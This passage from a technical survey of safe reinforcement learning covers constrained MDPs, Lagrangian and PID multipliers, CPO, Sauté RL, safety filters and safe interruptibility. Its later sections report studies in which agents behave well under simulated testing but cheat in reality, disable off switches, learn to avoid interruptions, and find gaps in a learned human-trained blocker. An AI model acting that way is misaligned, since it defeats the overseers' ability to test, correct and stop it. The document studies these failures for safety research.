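In the bridge example with a limit of 2, a policy that uses the bridge on a share $q$ of trips earns $6 + 4q$ on average, at an expected safety cost of $10q$. The highest average reward within the limit is 6.8, at $q = 0.2$. The robot still takes the full 10% risk on one trip in five, so the hazard occurs on 2% of trips.

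For a finite problem with a known model, linear programming finds the best policy, as Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, point out. The unknowns are the numbers $x(s,a)$, the expected discounted number of times the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$:

$$\max_{x \ge 0} \sum_{s,a} x(s,a)R(s,a) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{s,a} x(s,a)L(s,a) \le d,$$

$$\sum_a x(s',a) = \mu(s') + \gamma \sum_{s,a} P(s' \mid s,a)\,x(s,a) \quad \text{for every } s'.$$

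The second line requires the visits to each state $s'$ to equal the probability $\mu(s')$ of starting there plus the arrivals from elsewhere. In each state, the policy chooses actions in proportion to $x(s,a)$. In the bridge example, $x$ is 0.2 for the bridge and 0.8 for the detour.

### The multiplier as a second player

A learner without a model can't write down this program, so most methods put a price on harm. Let $J_R(\pi)$ be the policy's expected total reward, $J_L(\pi)$ its expected total safety cost, and $\lambda \ge 0$ the price of one unit of safety cost. The Lagrangian is

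$$G(\pi,\lambda) = J_R(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_L(\pi) - d\big).$$

Now let an opponent choose $\lambda$ to make $G$ as small as possible. If the policy exceeds the limit, the opponent can raise $\lambda$ without end and push $G$ towards $-\infty$. If the policy is within the limit, the opponent's best choice is $\lambda = 0$, or any price at all when the cost is exactly $d$, and $G$ equals the reward. The CMDP is therefore the same problem as

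$$\max_\pi \min_{\lambda \ge 0} G(\pi,\lambda).$$

The Lagrangian form of a constrained Markov decision process is a zero-sum game between the policy and a multiplier that sets the penalty for violating the constraint. The multiplier only changes the policy's training objective. Unlike DESTA's safety policy, it never acts in the environment.

| Multiplier | $G$ for always using the bridge, $10 - 8\lambda$ | $G$ for always taking the detour, $6 + 2\lambda$ |
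|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 6 |
| 0.4 | 6.8 | 6.8 |
| 1 | 2 | 8 |

When the multiplier is 0.4, both routes are worth 6.8, so the policy can't gain by changing how often it crosses. At $q = 0.2$, the expected cost is exactly 2, so the player who sets the multiplier can't gain by changing it. The pair is therefore a Nash equilibrium. Because this game is zero-sum, all its equilibria have the same value. In the intervention game, the safety policy's cost could be anything from 0 to 5, depending on the equilibrium.

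### Zero duality gap

In practice, algorithms solve the game in the opposite order. They find the best policy for a given Lagrange multiplier, then look for the multiplier that minimizes this best value. This is the dual problem. Its solution is never below the true optimum, and the difference between the two is called the duality gap. Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019) prove in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* that the gap is zero for CMDPs, although the reward is not a concave function of the policy.

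Their proof uses visit counts like $x$. Reward and safety cost are both linear in these counts, and any mixture of two policies' visit counts is the visit counts of some third policy. The best achievable reward is therefore a concave function of the limit, as a zero duality gap requires. In the bridge example, that function is $6 + 0.4d$ up to $d = 10$ and flat at 10 after that. The multiplier is the slope of this function, so below $d = 10$, permitting one more unit of harm raises the best achievable reward by 0.4.

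The theorem assumes that rewards and costs are bounded and that some policy keeps its cost strictly below the limit (Slater's condition). A limit of 0 violates the second assumption because safety costs are never negative. The policy must also be allowed to randomise. If the robot had to use the same route on every trip, its best reward within the limit would be 6, while the dual problem would still have a value of 6.8.

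A neural network can represent only some policies, but Paternain and colleagues show that the resulting gap is at most a constant times $\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$, where $\epsilon$ measures how badly the network approximates the policies it can't represent. They concede that this bound doesn't cover many networks used in practice, because they output only the mean of a distribution and sometimes its variance. For a steering policy of that kind, the distribution has a single peak, so the policy can't go left on 20% of trips and right on 80% without sometimes going down the middle.

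Uncertainty about the environment can also make strong duality fail. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives an example in which a transition probability may lie anywhere in a range. The duality gap is positive in this example and disappears when the range shrinks to a single value.

### Why learners swing

A zero gap means that the right penalty exists, but that penalty doesn't identify the right policy. At a penalty of 0.39 the robot should always cross, at 0.41 it should never cross, and at 0.4 every mixture of the two is equally good, so no fixed penalty singles out the policy that crosses on 20% of trips. Achiam and colleagues found the same abrupt change with a simulated four-legged robot. A penalty weight of 1 produced a policy with massive safety costs, and a weight of 5 produced one that never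 learned to earn any reward.

Lagrangian methods adjust the price as they go, by

$$\lambda_{k+1} = \max\big(0,\ \lambda_k + \eta\,(J_L(\pi_k) - d)\big).$$

With $\eta = 0.015$ and a policy that always plays its best response, the bridge example goes like this:

| Updates | Multiplier before each update | Route | Expected cost per trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | 0, 0.12, 0.24, 0.36 | bridge | 10 |
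| 5–7 | 0.48, 0.45, 0.42 | detour | 0 |
| 8 | 0.39 | bridge | 10 |
| 9–12 | 0.51, 0.48, 0.45, 0.42 | detour | 0 |

After update 12 the multiplier is back at 0.39, so updates 8 to 12 repeat forever. The robot crosses in one update out of five, so its long-run average matches the CMDP solution of exactly 20%. But if training stops at an arbitrary update, there is a one in five chance that the deployed policy always crosses, which causes five times the permitted harm. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) makes use of the swings by including the multiplier in the state. A single policy can then learn what to do at each value of the multiplier, and the changes in the multiplier produce the mixture.

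Learning more gradually doesn't remove the swings. If $q$ follows the gradient of $G$ at rate $a$ and the multiplier moves at rate $b$, then, away from the boundaries,

$$\dot q = a\,(4 - 10\lambda), \qquad \dot\lambda = b\,(10q - 2), \qquad \text{so} \qquad \ddot q = -100ab\,(q - 0.2).$$

That is the equation of a weight on a spring without friction. The share of crossings swings around 20% and never settles.

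### PID Lagrangian methods

Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, recognised this as a familiar problem in control engineering. The usual multiplier adds up past violations, which engineers call integral control. It reacts late. In the spring equation, the price only passes 0.4 on its way up when crossings are already at their peak. Stooke and colleagues add two faster terms:

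$$\lambda = \max\big(0,\ K_P\,\Delta + K_I\,I + K_D\,\partial\big).$$

Here $\Delta$ is the current cost minus the limit, $I$ is the running sum of $\Delta$ (kept at 0 or above), and $\partial$ is the latest rise in cost, or 0 if the cost fell. The constants $K_P$, $K_I$ and $K_D$ set the strength of each term. In the bridge example, the proportional term adds $-100aK_P\,\dot q$ to the right-hand side of the spring equation. This acts as friction, so the share of crossings settles at 20%.

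They tested the method with PPO in Safety Gym, where the ordinary multiplier produced oscillations or overshoot in most environments. On a task in which a four-legged robot presses buttons, the proportional term damped the oscillations at all four cost limits they plotted, and the derivative term removed the overshoot. Raising $K_I$ alone also stopped the oscillations, but the multiplier then jumped between extremes and the return fell. The method does not guarantee that any particular policy during training is within the limit.

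Mguni and colleagues list these oscillations as a weakness of CMDP methods. Their own learners can also cycle in the bridge example, and DESTA has no counterpart to the proportional term.

### Constrained Policy Optimization

CPO tries to keep every policy near the limit, not just the last one. It changes the policy a little at a time, within a "trust region" where it can predict the effects of a change from data it already has. The prediction uses the advantage $A(s,a)$, which is how much more reward action $a$ brings than the current policy's average in state $s$, and the corresponding cost advantage $A_L(s,a)$. Each update solves

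$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}\big[A(s,a)\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_L(\pi_k) + \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[A_L(s,a)\big]}{1-\gamma} \le d, \qquad \bar D_{KL}(\pi,\pi_k) \le \delta.$$

The states come from the current policy $\pi_k$ and the actions from the new policy $\pi$. $\bar D_{KL}$ is the average Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how much the two policies' action probabilities differ.

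With exact estimates and $\delta = 0.01$, a robot that starts by crossing on 10% of trips would move to about 14.5%, then 19.7%, then 20%, and stop there. CPO computes the multiplier from scratch at every update, so past violations don't accumulate in it and cause overshooting.

There are several reasons why the limit may still be broken during training. The estimate uses the states that the old policy visits, and the new policy may visit others. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) explains that such an estimate matches the true objective in value and slope at the current policy, which says little about large steps. Achiam and colleagues bound the damage:

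$$J_L(\pi_{k+1}) \le d + \frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon_L}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

where $\epsilon_L$ is the largest average cost advantage, in absolute value, that the new policy has in any state. At $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\delta = 0.01$, the extra term is about $1{,}400\,\epsilon_L$. If an unsafe step costs 1, the discounted total can't exceed 100 anyway, so the bound is empty unless $\epsilon_L$ is below about 0.07.

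Sampling errors are a more ordinary cause of violations. At the optimum in the bridge example, about 13% of 100-trip batches contain no hazard. From such a batch, CPO would estimate the cost as 0 and raise the share of crossings to about 26%, the most the trust region allows. The true expected cost there is 2.6, a mild violation that the next batch may well correct.

If the current policy is so far over the cost limit that no update within the trust region can bring it back under, CPO takes a step to reduce cost without regard to reward. This is a kind of recovery, but it happens after the robot has collected the harmful experience, whereas Recovery RL switches policies before the robot acts. To leave some room for error, Achiam and colleagues also add to the safety cost a learned estimate of the chance of entering an unsafe state soon.

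In their experiments with simulated robots, CPO held the cost close to the limit, while a Lagrangian method with the same trust region often over- or under-corrected. Starting the multiplier at 1,000 kept the Lagrangian method safe in the simplest environments but could greatly reduce its reward. However, Stooke and colleagues cite a 2019 comparison in Safety Gym in which simple Lagrangian methods did as well as CPO or better.

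C-TRPO, from *Embedding Safety into RL* (2024), builds the cost limit into the measure of distance between policies, so that the trust region contains only safe policies. Updates then tend to move parallel to the limit rather than directly toward it. According to *CSPO* (2026), this makes progress near the limit conservative but stable, and C-TRPO still needs a recovery step that reduces cost when the policy becomes unsafe.

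### A limit on harm or a price per override

A cost limit is in units of harm, so a designer who sets $d = 2$ knows that a correctly solved CMDP will allow at most 2 units of expected harm per trip, however many bridges there are. On the route with twenty bridges, where each crossing has an expected harm of 4, the robot may make at most one crossing every two trips on average.

DESTA's intervention cost $c$ is a penalty for each override, and the harm that results from a given penalty depends on the environment. At $c = 5$, the expected harm is 0 with the single bridge and 80 with the twenty bridges. The only general limit on harm is weak. Overriding at every step would add a total discounted penalty of at most $c/(1-\gamma)$, or 500 at $\gamma = 0.99$, so an optimal safety policy never permits more than 500 units of discounted harm beyond what would remain under constant overriding.

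The two formulations sometimes lead to the same behaviour. This happens trivially when the task policy's favourite behaviour is already within the limit and no override is worth $c$. It also happens when the decisions don't affect one another, every override gives up the same reward $\ell$, and the limit doesn't require a random mixture. At price $\lambda$, the CMDP rejects a risky action if the harm it would add exceeds $\ell/\lambda$, and the safety policy rejects it if that harm exceeds $c$. The rules agree when

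$$c = \ell/\lambda.$$

In the bridge example, $4/0.4 = 10$, which is exactly the intervention cost at which the safety policy has no preference.

With a limit of 2, though, no intervention cost makes a deterministic safety policy reproduce the CMDP's solution. The robot never crosses if the intervention cost is below 10, and always crosses if it is above 10. At exactly 10, a randomised safety policy could reproduce the solution by overriding 80% of the crossings, but it would have no reason to choose that share over any other.

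Random mixtures aren't the only obstacle. Suppose each trip has two rivers to cross, with a limit of 10 on the expected harm.

| River | Extra reward for using the bridge | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|
| North | 4 | 10 |
| South | 1 | 8 |

The CMDP solution uses the north bridge and takes the detour in the south, because crossing in the north gains more reward per unit of harm. To match it, a DESTA safety policy would have to override the south crossing, which is less harmful, and allow the north one. No value of $c$ makes the safety policy do that. It overrides both crossings if $c$ is below 8, only the north one if $c$ is between 8 and 10, and neither if $c$ is above 10.

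The CMDP's main strength is that it makes the trade-off between reward and safety explicit and uses the permitted harm where it brings the most reward. It also needs no backup policy, so the designer deploys only one policy, with no switch to test and no second network to run. Yu and colleagues kept the adjustable multiplier in SEditor, even though SEditor outscored the Lagrangian baselines.

But the CMDP's robot uses up its risk limit even when it gains almost nothing by doing so. If the detour's reward rose from 6 to 9.99, the robot would still cross the bridge on one trip in five, for an average gain of 0.002 per trip. If the bridge's reward were 1,000, it would cross exactly as often, because the multiplier adjusts the penalty for risk until the robot uses up the limit. A designer who wants the robot to take risks to deliver blood but not pizza has to set a separate limit for each, or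 fix the penalty and give up control of the total risk.

The single policy is also a single point of failure. If it has learned the wrong thing about a bridge, no second policy can keep the agent out of the river. The designer can't add safety to a finished controller without retraining it, whereas DESTA added safety to Dijkstra's algorithm. In the small environments where Goodall and Belardinelli tested RECREG, the baselines, including CPO and Lagrangian versions of PPO and TRPO, met the safety target less consistently than RECREG, and often earned less reward when they did meet it.

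### Safety with probability one

Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, require every episode to stay within the limit, not just the average. Their method adds the remaining safety budget $z_t$ to the state:

$$z_0 = d, \qquad z_{t+1} = \frac{z_t - L(s_t,a_t)}{\gamma_L},$$

where $\gamma_L$ is the discount factor for safety costs. Once $z_t$ falls below 0, a large penalty $n$ replaces the reward at every step. What remains is an ordinary MDP, so any standard algorithm can train on it. LICRA's counter of remaining actions is the same device applied to actions instead of harm.

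On the route with twenty bridges and a budget of 100, the robot can cross bridges until the first hazard uses up its budget, then take detours for the rest of the trip. A policy based only on the robot's position can't do this. The chance of a hazard is still 56%, but there is never a second one, so the expected harm falls from 80 to about 56.

With the single bridge and a budget of 2, one hazard far exceeds the budget, so the robot always takes the detour, as it does under the strict shield. Oh and colleagues describe their zero-failure problem as the limiting case of a CMDP with a budget of exactly zero.

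Sootla and colleagues prove that with an infinite penalty, an optimal policy stays within the budget with probability 1, provided that some policy can. A real learner needs a finite penalty, so it can again trade safety against reward. If a hazard replaces the trip's reward with $-n$, the expected reward for crossing is $9 - 0.1n$, so the detour is better once $n$ exceeds 30. If the hazard occurred on only one crossing in a million, $n$ would have to exceed about 4 million. In the experiments, raising $n$ from 0 to 100 reduced the number of episodes over budget, but values of 10,000 and 100,000 produced new outliers, which the researchers attributed to numerical problems.

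The experiments used five seeds per method and tested most policies on 100 episodes each. On a pendulum task, Sauté versions of PPO, TRPO and SAC stayed within the budget in every test episode, while CPO and the Lagrangian methods sometimes exceeded it. On a double pendulum, where only the starting position was random, CPO and Lagrangian TRPO met the budget on average by going over it from some starting positions and staying under it from others. In Safety Gym, a few Sauté episodes went over budget, so "probability one" describes the ideal solution and not the trained networks.

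One policy can also serve many limits. Sootla and colleagues trained a policy with budgets drawn at random between 5 and 100, and could then choose the budget at test time. However, the method doesn't prevent violations during training, because the learner has to run out of budget to discover the penalty. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) extends state augmentation to tasks that never end, where the aim is a high average reward per step.

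### The four formulations side by side

The entries below describe each formulation when somebody has solved it correctly. Learned approximations promise less.

| | Promise | Prior knowledge | Safety during training | Treatment of lost reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intervention game (DESTA) | overrides only when this saves more than $c$; no chosen limit on harm | none, but $c$ needs tuning for each task | aims for few violations, without a guarantee | plays no part in the decision to override |
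| Shielding | no violation of a formal rule, or a limited risk of one | a model of what can happen, the rule and a safe starting state | from the first step, if the model is right | plays no part in what the shield blocks; the learner maximises reward among the permitted actions |
| Worst-case game | no failure under any disturbance in a stated set | a model or simulator, a safety margin and the set of disturbances | from the first step, for any task policy behind an exact filter | plays no part in the safety policy's choice |
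| CMDP | expected total safety cost of at most $d$ | none beyond the cost signal and the limit | usually only after convergence; approximately at each update with CPO | weighed against harm, at a price that adjusts until the policy meets the limit |

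## What being overridden does to the task policy

DESTA, shields and worst-case filters can replace actions while the task policy is still learning, and the steps where they do so end up in its training data. Suppose the task policy proposes the bridge, the safety policy sends the robot on the detour instead, and the robot receives a reward of 6. The learner can record that reward for the bridge or for the detour, and this choice determines what the task policy learns.

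### Proposed and executed actions

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, add one component to the ordinary MDP to describe this situation. Their Modified-Action Markov Decision Process (MAMDP) is

$$(S, A, P, P_A, R, \gamma),$$

where $P_A(a \mid \pi, s)$ is the probability that the agent executes action $a$ in state $s$ when its policy is $\pi$. Without overrides, this is just $\pi(a \mid s)$. Because $P_A$ can depend on the whole policy, the model also covers a supervisor who tests the policy in simulation before letting it act. It covers accidental changes too, such as a damaged motor.

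In the bridge example, suppose the safety policy catches 80% of bridge proposals. It either sends the robot on the detour, for a reward of 6, or cancels the trip, for a reward of 0.

| Effect of an override | Bridge, crediting the proposed action | Bridge, crediting the executed action | Detour |
|---|---|---|---|
| robot takes the detour | 6.8 | 10 | 6 |
| trip cancelled | 2 | 10 | 6 |

Crediting reward to the proposed action teaches the task policy how much reward its proposals lead to when a safety policy can override them. If overrides cancel the trip, it learns to propose the detour. If the reward is credited to the executed action instead, the task policy learns the value of actually taking each route, so it keeps proposing the bridge even though overrides cancel four trips in five.

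If the safety policy overrides every proposal to cross the bridge, the robot never crosses, so a learner that credits executed actions never updates its estimate of the bridge's value. A robot whose estimate started at 0 takes the detour. If the robot crossed a few times before the safety policy learned to stop it, its estimate still reflects the reward of 10, and it proposes the bridge forever.

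This changes the earlier cycle, in which the task policy drifted towards the detour because both proposals earned 6. A learner that credits executed actions doesn't value the two proposals equally, so it doesn't drift, and the safety policy incurs a penalty for an override on every trip. DESTA's task policy may well behave like this, because it trains on data that include actions it never proposed. Recovery RL credits the proposed action instead.

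### Which algorithms ignore overrides

Q-learning ignores overrides if its data contain the executed actions. It looks for values that satisfy

$$Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max_{a'} Q(s',a')\big],$$

and $P_A$ appears nowhere in this equation. The solution is therefore the same as in an environment without overrides. Langlois and Everitt prove that Q-learning converges to it if the agent executes every action in every state infinitely often.

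Sarsa is related to Q-learning but uses the value of the next action instead of the maximum value over all actions. It has two variants, which differ when that next action is overridden. "Virtual Sarsa" draws the next action from the task policy and ignores overrides, as Q-learning does. "Empirical Sarsa" uses the action that the agent executes, so it takes later overrides into account, but it still chooses the current action as if nobody would replace it.

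Evolution strategies try variations of a whole policy and keep those that earn the most reward. These methods account for every override, including the current one.

An agent that accounts for overrides can avoid them by changing its surroundings, for example by disabling an off switch. It can also change its proposals, or its whole policy, so that the supervisor has no reason to step in. Langlois and Everitt show that Empirical Sarsa has an incentive only to change its surroundings, evolution strategies have both incentives, and Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa have neither.

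They tested this with a task that an agent can do in simulation or in reality. Doing the task honestly earns 0 in simulation and 2 in reality, and exploiting a flaw in the reward earns 1 more in either place. If the agent is in reality, a supervisor first simulates its policy and aborts the task, for a reward of −3, if the simulated agent cheats. One time in ten, the agent ends up in the place it didn't choose. All 100 training runs of each algorithm gave the same result:

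| Algorithm | Chooses | In simulation | In reality | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, Virtual Sarsa | reality | cheats | tries to cheat, aborted | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | simulation | cheats | tries to cheat, aborted | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategies | reality | honest | cheats | 2.7 |

An agent that chose reality and was honest everywhere would earn 1.8. Evolution strategies produced a policy that earns more by behaving well under test and cheating in reality. Langlois and Everitt say the lowest-scoring agents are arguably preferable, because they make the flaw in the reward obvious to the supervisor.

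Ignoring modifications to its actions can also lead an agent to behave badly. In one small grid world, an agent could disable its off switch, and in another it could drink whisky that made its later actions partly random. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa left the switch alone but drank the whisky, while Empirical Sarsa and evolution strategies disabled the switch and avoided the whisky. A designer can get the right behaviour in both cases by crediting the proposed action when the whisky changes what the agent does, and the executed action when the supervisor does.

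DESTA and Recovery RL both use SAC, which draws the next action in its update from the current policy, much like Virtual Sarsa. SAC would probably also ignore overrides if its data contains the executed actions, but the convergence proofs cover only tables of values, not neural networks.

### Safe interruptibility

The result for Q-learning generalises one by Orseau and Armstrong (2016), in *Safely Interruptible Agents*. They asked how an operator can repeatedly interrupt a learning robot without teaching it to avoid interruptions. In their example, a warehouse robot earns 1 for carrying in a box from outside and 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors. When it rains, which is half the time, the operator has to shut down the robot and carry it inside, and the robot earns 0. Going out for a box therefore earns 0.5 on average, so the robot learns to stay indoors, although the operator did not mean to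 discourage it from going out.

Their interruptions have a rule $I(s)$ for when to interrupt, a policy $\pi^{\text{INT}}$ that takes over, and a probability $\theta_t$ that an interruption takes effect. The robot then follows

$$\theta_t I(s)\,\pi^{\text{INT}}(a \mid s) + \big(1-\theta_t I(s)\big)\,\pi(a \mid s).$$

The policy $\pi$ is safely interruptible if, for any rule and any takeover policy, there is a sequence $\theta_t$ rising to 1 for which $\pi$ still becomes optimal for the original task. It must end up choosing actions as if nobody would interrupt it again.

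Q-learning has this property, but ordinary Sarsa doesn't. In the counterexample, with $\gamma = 0.5$, the best behaviour is worth 2 without interruptions but at most 1.75 when they take effect at least half the time. Another behaviour avoids all interruptions and is worth 1.8, so Sarsa learns that one. Virtual Sarsa fixes this by drawing the next action in Sarsa's update from the uninterrupted policy.

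Some interruptions have to fail because the learner must keep trying every action. One schedule that satisfies the proof lets an interruption fail with probability $1/\log t$, which is about 7% after a million steps. Another uses probability $1/\sqrt{n}$ on the $n$th visit to a state, which falls much faster. In the bridge example, though, it would still let through about 2,000 of the first million crossings that the operator tried to stop. These schedules are more suitable for bringing a robot in from the rain than for preventing deaths.

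Safe interruptibility also assumes the task's reward is correct. In the bridge example, a safely interruptible robot learns that crossing the bridge earns 10 and proposes it, because its reward doesn't account for the hazard.

Orseau and Armstrong left open whether policy-search methods can easily be made safely interruptible. The later experiments with evolution strategies show that at least one such method isn't safely interruptible without modification.

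When several agents learn together, interrupting one can affect what another learns. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) describes two self-driving cars on a narrow road. Adam, who is in the front car, often takes control and brakes, except when Bob's car is so close behind that braking could cause a collision. The goal of both cars is to go fast, so Bob's car learns to follow so closely that Adam no longer dares to use his override, even though it still works.

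The paper drops the requirement that agents become optimal, because agents learning together may never converge. It requires only that interruptions not change what an agent learns from a given action. Q-learners meet this condition if they observe everyone's actions and explore enough. They don't meet it if they see only their own actions, because interrupting one agent changes the reward another receives for the same action. A signal that marks interrupted steps solves this problem by letting every agent discard them.

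Discarding data is safe here only because the decision to interrupt doesn't depend on how the action turns out. If an operator interrupted only the crossings that were about to go wrong, the bridge would appear free of hazards in the remaining data.

### A person as the safety policy

In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) had a person act as the safety policy. The person watched in slow motion as an agent learned an Atari game. Whenever the agent proposed a catastrophic action, the person replaced it with a safe one and penalized the agent. After about four and a half hours, a neural network trained on the person's decisions, called the Blocker, took over and supervised the agent at full speed for another 12 to 24 hours.

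The researchers chose catastrophes that a player can avoid at the last moment, so the person needed no skill at the game. In *Pong* the paddle must not go near the bottom of the screen, and in *Space Invaders* the player must not shoot its own barriers. The agents learned both games well without a catastrophe. The *Pong* Blocker also stopped every catastrophe when the researchers attached it to other agents, including one trained to seek out the forbidden zone.

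The Blocker failed in *Road Runner*, where the agent must not lose a life on the first level. If the agent dies at the right moment, it repeats part of that level, which earns more points than struggling with the next one. The Blocker stopped the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the agent found that it could run along the top of the screen to the corner and wait there for the Coyote to kill it. The Blocker had presumably been trained on too few examples like this to recognise the danger, and the death rate rose almost to that of an unsupervised agent.

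Saunders and colleagues then spent 20 minutes correcting labels in the training data and retrained the Blocker. Deaths fell from 20 to 1 per 10,000 frames, compared with 50 without supervision.

The cost in human time grows quickly when catastrophes are rare. In *Pong*, the Blocker needed about 120 examples of attempted catastrophes, the agent produced one every 166 observations, and each observation took the person 0.8 seconds:

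$$0.8 \times 166 \times 120 \approx 16{,}000 \text{ seconds, or } 4.4 \text{ hours}.$$

An agent that already avoided most catastrophes might attempt one only once every 100,000 observations. Collecting the same 120 examples would then take about 110 days of uninterrupted watching, so a careful agent takes longer to supervise this way than a reckless one. Later methods such as ISAACS train safety policies against simulated failures, which avoids the labelling but requires a simulator.

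### Dependence on the safety policy

A task policy that always runs with a safety policy may never learn to act safely without one. If the safety policy overrides every bridge proposal and the task policy receives no penalty, a robot that proposes the bridge on every trip has a perfect safety record. Without the safety policy, the hazard occurs on one trip in ten.

DESTA allows this because the intervention cost counts only against the safety policy. SAILR, which aims to deploy the task policy alone, prevents it by penalising proposals that trigger an intervention.

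In the bridge example, any penalty breaks the tie if the safety policy catches every crossing. If it catches only 80%, a penalty of $p$ per override makes a bridge proposal worth

$$0.2 \times 10 + 0.8 \times (6-p) = 6.8 - 0.8p,$$

and the detour is better only if $p$ is above 1. The learner has to charge the penalty to the proposed action. If it charged the executed action, the detour would get the blame for overrides that the bridge proposals caused.

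A task policy may keep depending on the safety policy even when it is penalised for being overridden. Saunders and colleagues penalised blocked actions, but the *Pong* agent still attempted about one catastrophe in every 80 episodes after it had mastered the game. The attempts ended when they turned off the agent's learning and made it always choose its most probable action. While the agent was learning, the probability of a catastrophic action kept drifting, from one in a billion up to 0.3, because once the agent rarely tried the forbidden action, it was rarely penalised and forgot the penalty. A second agent that received the penalties but had no Blocker never stopped causing catastrophes.

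Penalties also reward the task policy for finding the safety policy's mistakes. If the safety policy is exact, the task policy can avoid overrides only by proposing safe actions, but if there are gaps, it can also propose harmful actions that the safety policy doesn't recognise. This happened in *Road Runner*, though the extra points there would have encouraged it even without the penalty. A learner that ignores overrides has no such incentive, but it also never learns to manage without the safety policy. Which danger is bigger depends mostly on whether anyone intends to remove the safety policy later.

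### Whether a perfect filter lowers performance

If the safety policy stays in place permanently, dependence matters less, and the concern becomes how much reward the overrides cost. The theorem on perfect filters by Oh and colleagues addresses this concern. Let $\Omega^*$ be the maximal safe set and $A_{\text{safe}}(s)$ the actions in state $s$ that are certain to keep the system inside it. A perfect filter $\phi$ satisfies

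$$\phi(s,a) \in A_{\text{safe}}(s) \ \text{for every } a, \qquad \phi(s,a) = a \ \text{for every } a \in A_{\text{safe}}(s).$$

They treat the filter as part of the environment. In the resulting "filtered MDP", proposing $a$ has the reward and the transition probabilities of $\phi(s,a)$, and the learner credits the proposed action. The theorem has three parts:

- During training, the system never leaves $\Omega^*$, whatever the task policy proposes.
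- An algorithm that converges on ordinary MDPs with bounded rewards also converges on the filtered one, provided its usual conditions, such as sufficient exploration, still hold.
- If a task policy is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible value in the filtered MDP, then running it through the same filter gives a value within $\varepsilon$ of the best policy that never fails.

The first part follows from the definition of the filter, and the second from the fact that the filtered MDP is itself an ordinary MDP. For the third, compare the best value obtainable with a filter to the best value obtainable by choosing only safe actions. The filter turns every proposal into a safe action and leaves safe proposals alone, so the set of actions that the robot can execute is exactly $A_{\text{safe}}(s)$. Therefore

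$$\max_{a \in A}\Big\{R(s,\phi(s,a)) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')]\Big\} = \max_{a \in A_{\text{safe}}(s)}\Big\{R(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')]\Big\}$$

for any value function $V$, where $s'$ is the state after the executed action. Both problems thus have the same Bellman operator. Since it is a contraction, they also have the same optimal values.

The theorem partly answers the earlier objection to safety policies that disregard reward. Suppose the filter replaces every proposal to take the bridge with a detour that earns a reward of 2, although a better detour earns 6. The filter doesn't override proposals to take the better detour, so the task policy learns to propose it. The poor replacement therefore reduces reward during training but not at the optimum.

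When the 6-point detour is the only detour, proposing the bridge and proposing the detour are equally good in the filtered MDP. A task policy that always proposes the bridge satisfies the theorem, which is why the theorem requires the same filter at deployment.

It also assumes that

- the maximal safe set isn't empty, and every training episode starts inside it;
- rewards are bounded, and neither the rewards nor the transition probabilities change over time;
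- a perfect filter exists and doesn't change over time.

There are also some technical conditions for continuous states. The requirement that the filter be perfect is the hardest to meet. A filter that also blocks the better detour would cut the robot's best possible reward from 6 to 2, and more learning would not recover the difference.

### Tests with approximate filters

Oh and colleagues tested two approximate filters in Safety Gymnasium, a successor to Safety Gym. A simulated car either drove to a goal among pillars or followed a circle as fast as possible inside a square wall. One filter was value-based, and the other was rollout-based and required the car to reach a state known to be safe, such as standing still.

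The task policies trained with SAC for 100,000 steps on the goal task and 150,000 on the circle task, with five random seeds per method. The baselines were CPO and SAC without a filter, for which a violation ended the episode.

No run with the rollout-based filter had any violations. The value-based filter allowed some, but fewer than either baseline, SAC or CPO. Final returns with both filters matched or exceeded those of the baselines. On the circle task, the rollout-based filter also led to faster learning and a clearly higher return than the other methods. Oh and colleagues suggest that it kept the car from wasting time on the dangerous driving that high speed near the wall would otherwise have encouraged.

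The comparison is less even than it looks. The safety policy trained for two million steps before the task policies started, which is 13 to 20 times their own training budget. The violation counts for the task policies don't include that training. CPO's networks had 64 units per layer, compared with 256 for the SAC policies, and CPO hadn't finished learning within the budget. With more training, it caught up on the goal task and matched SAC and the value-based filter on the circle task.

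The tasks also offered little reward for taking risks. The circle lies inside the wall, and the car can usually reach the goal without going near a pillar, so the safest way to drive is also close to the most rewarding. On a task like the bridge, an unfiltered agent should outscore a filtered one. The tests are good evidence that a filter needn't interfere with learning, but they measure little of the reward lost when safety conflicts with the task.

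### When the safety policy is still learning

The theorem doesn't cover DESTA. It requires the rewards and transition probabilities of the filtered MDP to stay fixed, but DESTA's safety policy changes during training, and each change alters both. Early in training, an untrained safety policy lets the robot cross, and proposing the bridge earns a reward of 10. Later, the same proposal earns 6. A task policy that converges early has therefore solved a filtered MDP that no longer applies.

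DESTA's convergence theorem has the opposite limitation, because it assumes that the task policy is fixed. Combining the two results doesn't give a proof for two policies that learn at the same time, since each result assumes that one of the policies doesn't change.

Even a fully trained DESTA safety policy might not block every risky action. With an intervention cost of 12, it lets the robot cross the bridge. If the safety policy stayed fixed, the task policy could still converge to the best policy under it, but that policy would carry a 10% risk of a hazard.

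The simplest way to avoid this is to train the safety policy first, freeze it, and then train the task policy. The safety policy must then work with any task policy, which is the aim of training it against a worst-case opponent.

### Safety to Competence

Wu and colleagues apply this two-stage approach to competing robots in a method called Safety to Competence (S2C). The single-agent theorem doesn't apply directly, because a robot's reward and safety now depend on its opponent. They model the contest as a zero-sum Markov game in which a robot that breaks a safety rule loses at once. An action counts as safe only if it keeps the robot in its maximal safe set whatever the opponent does.

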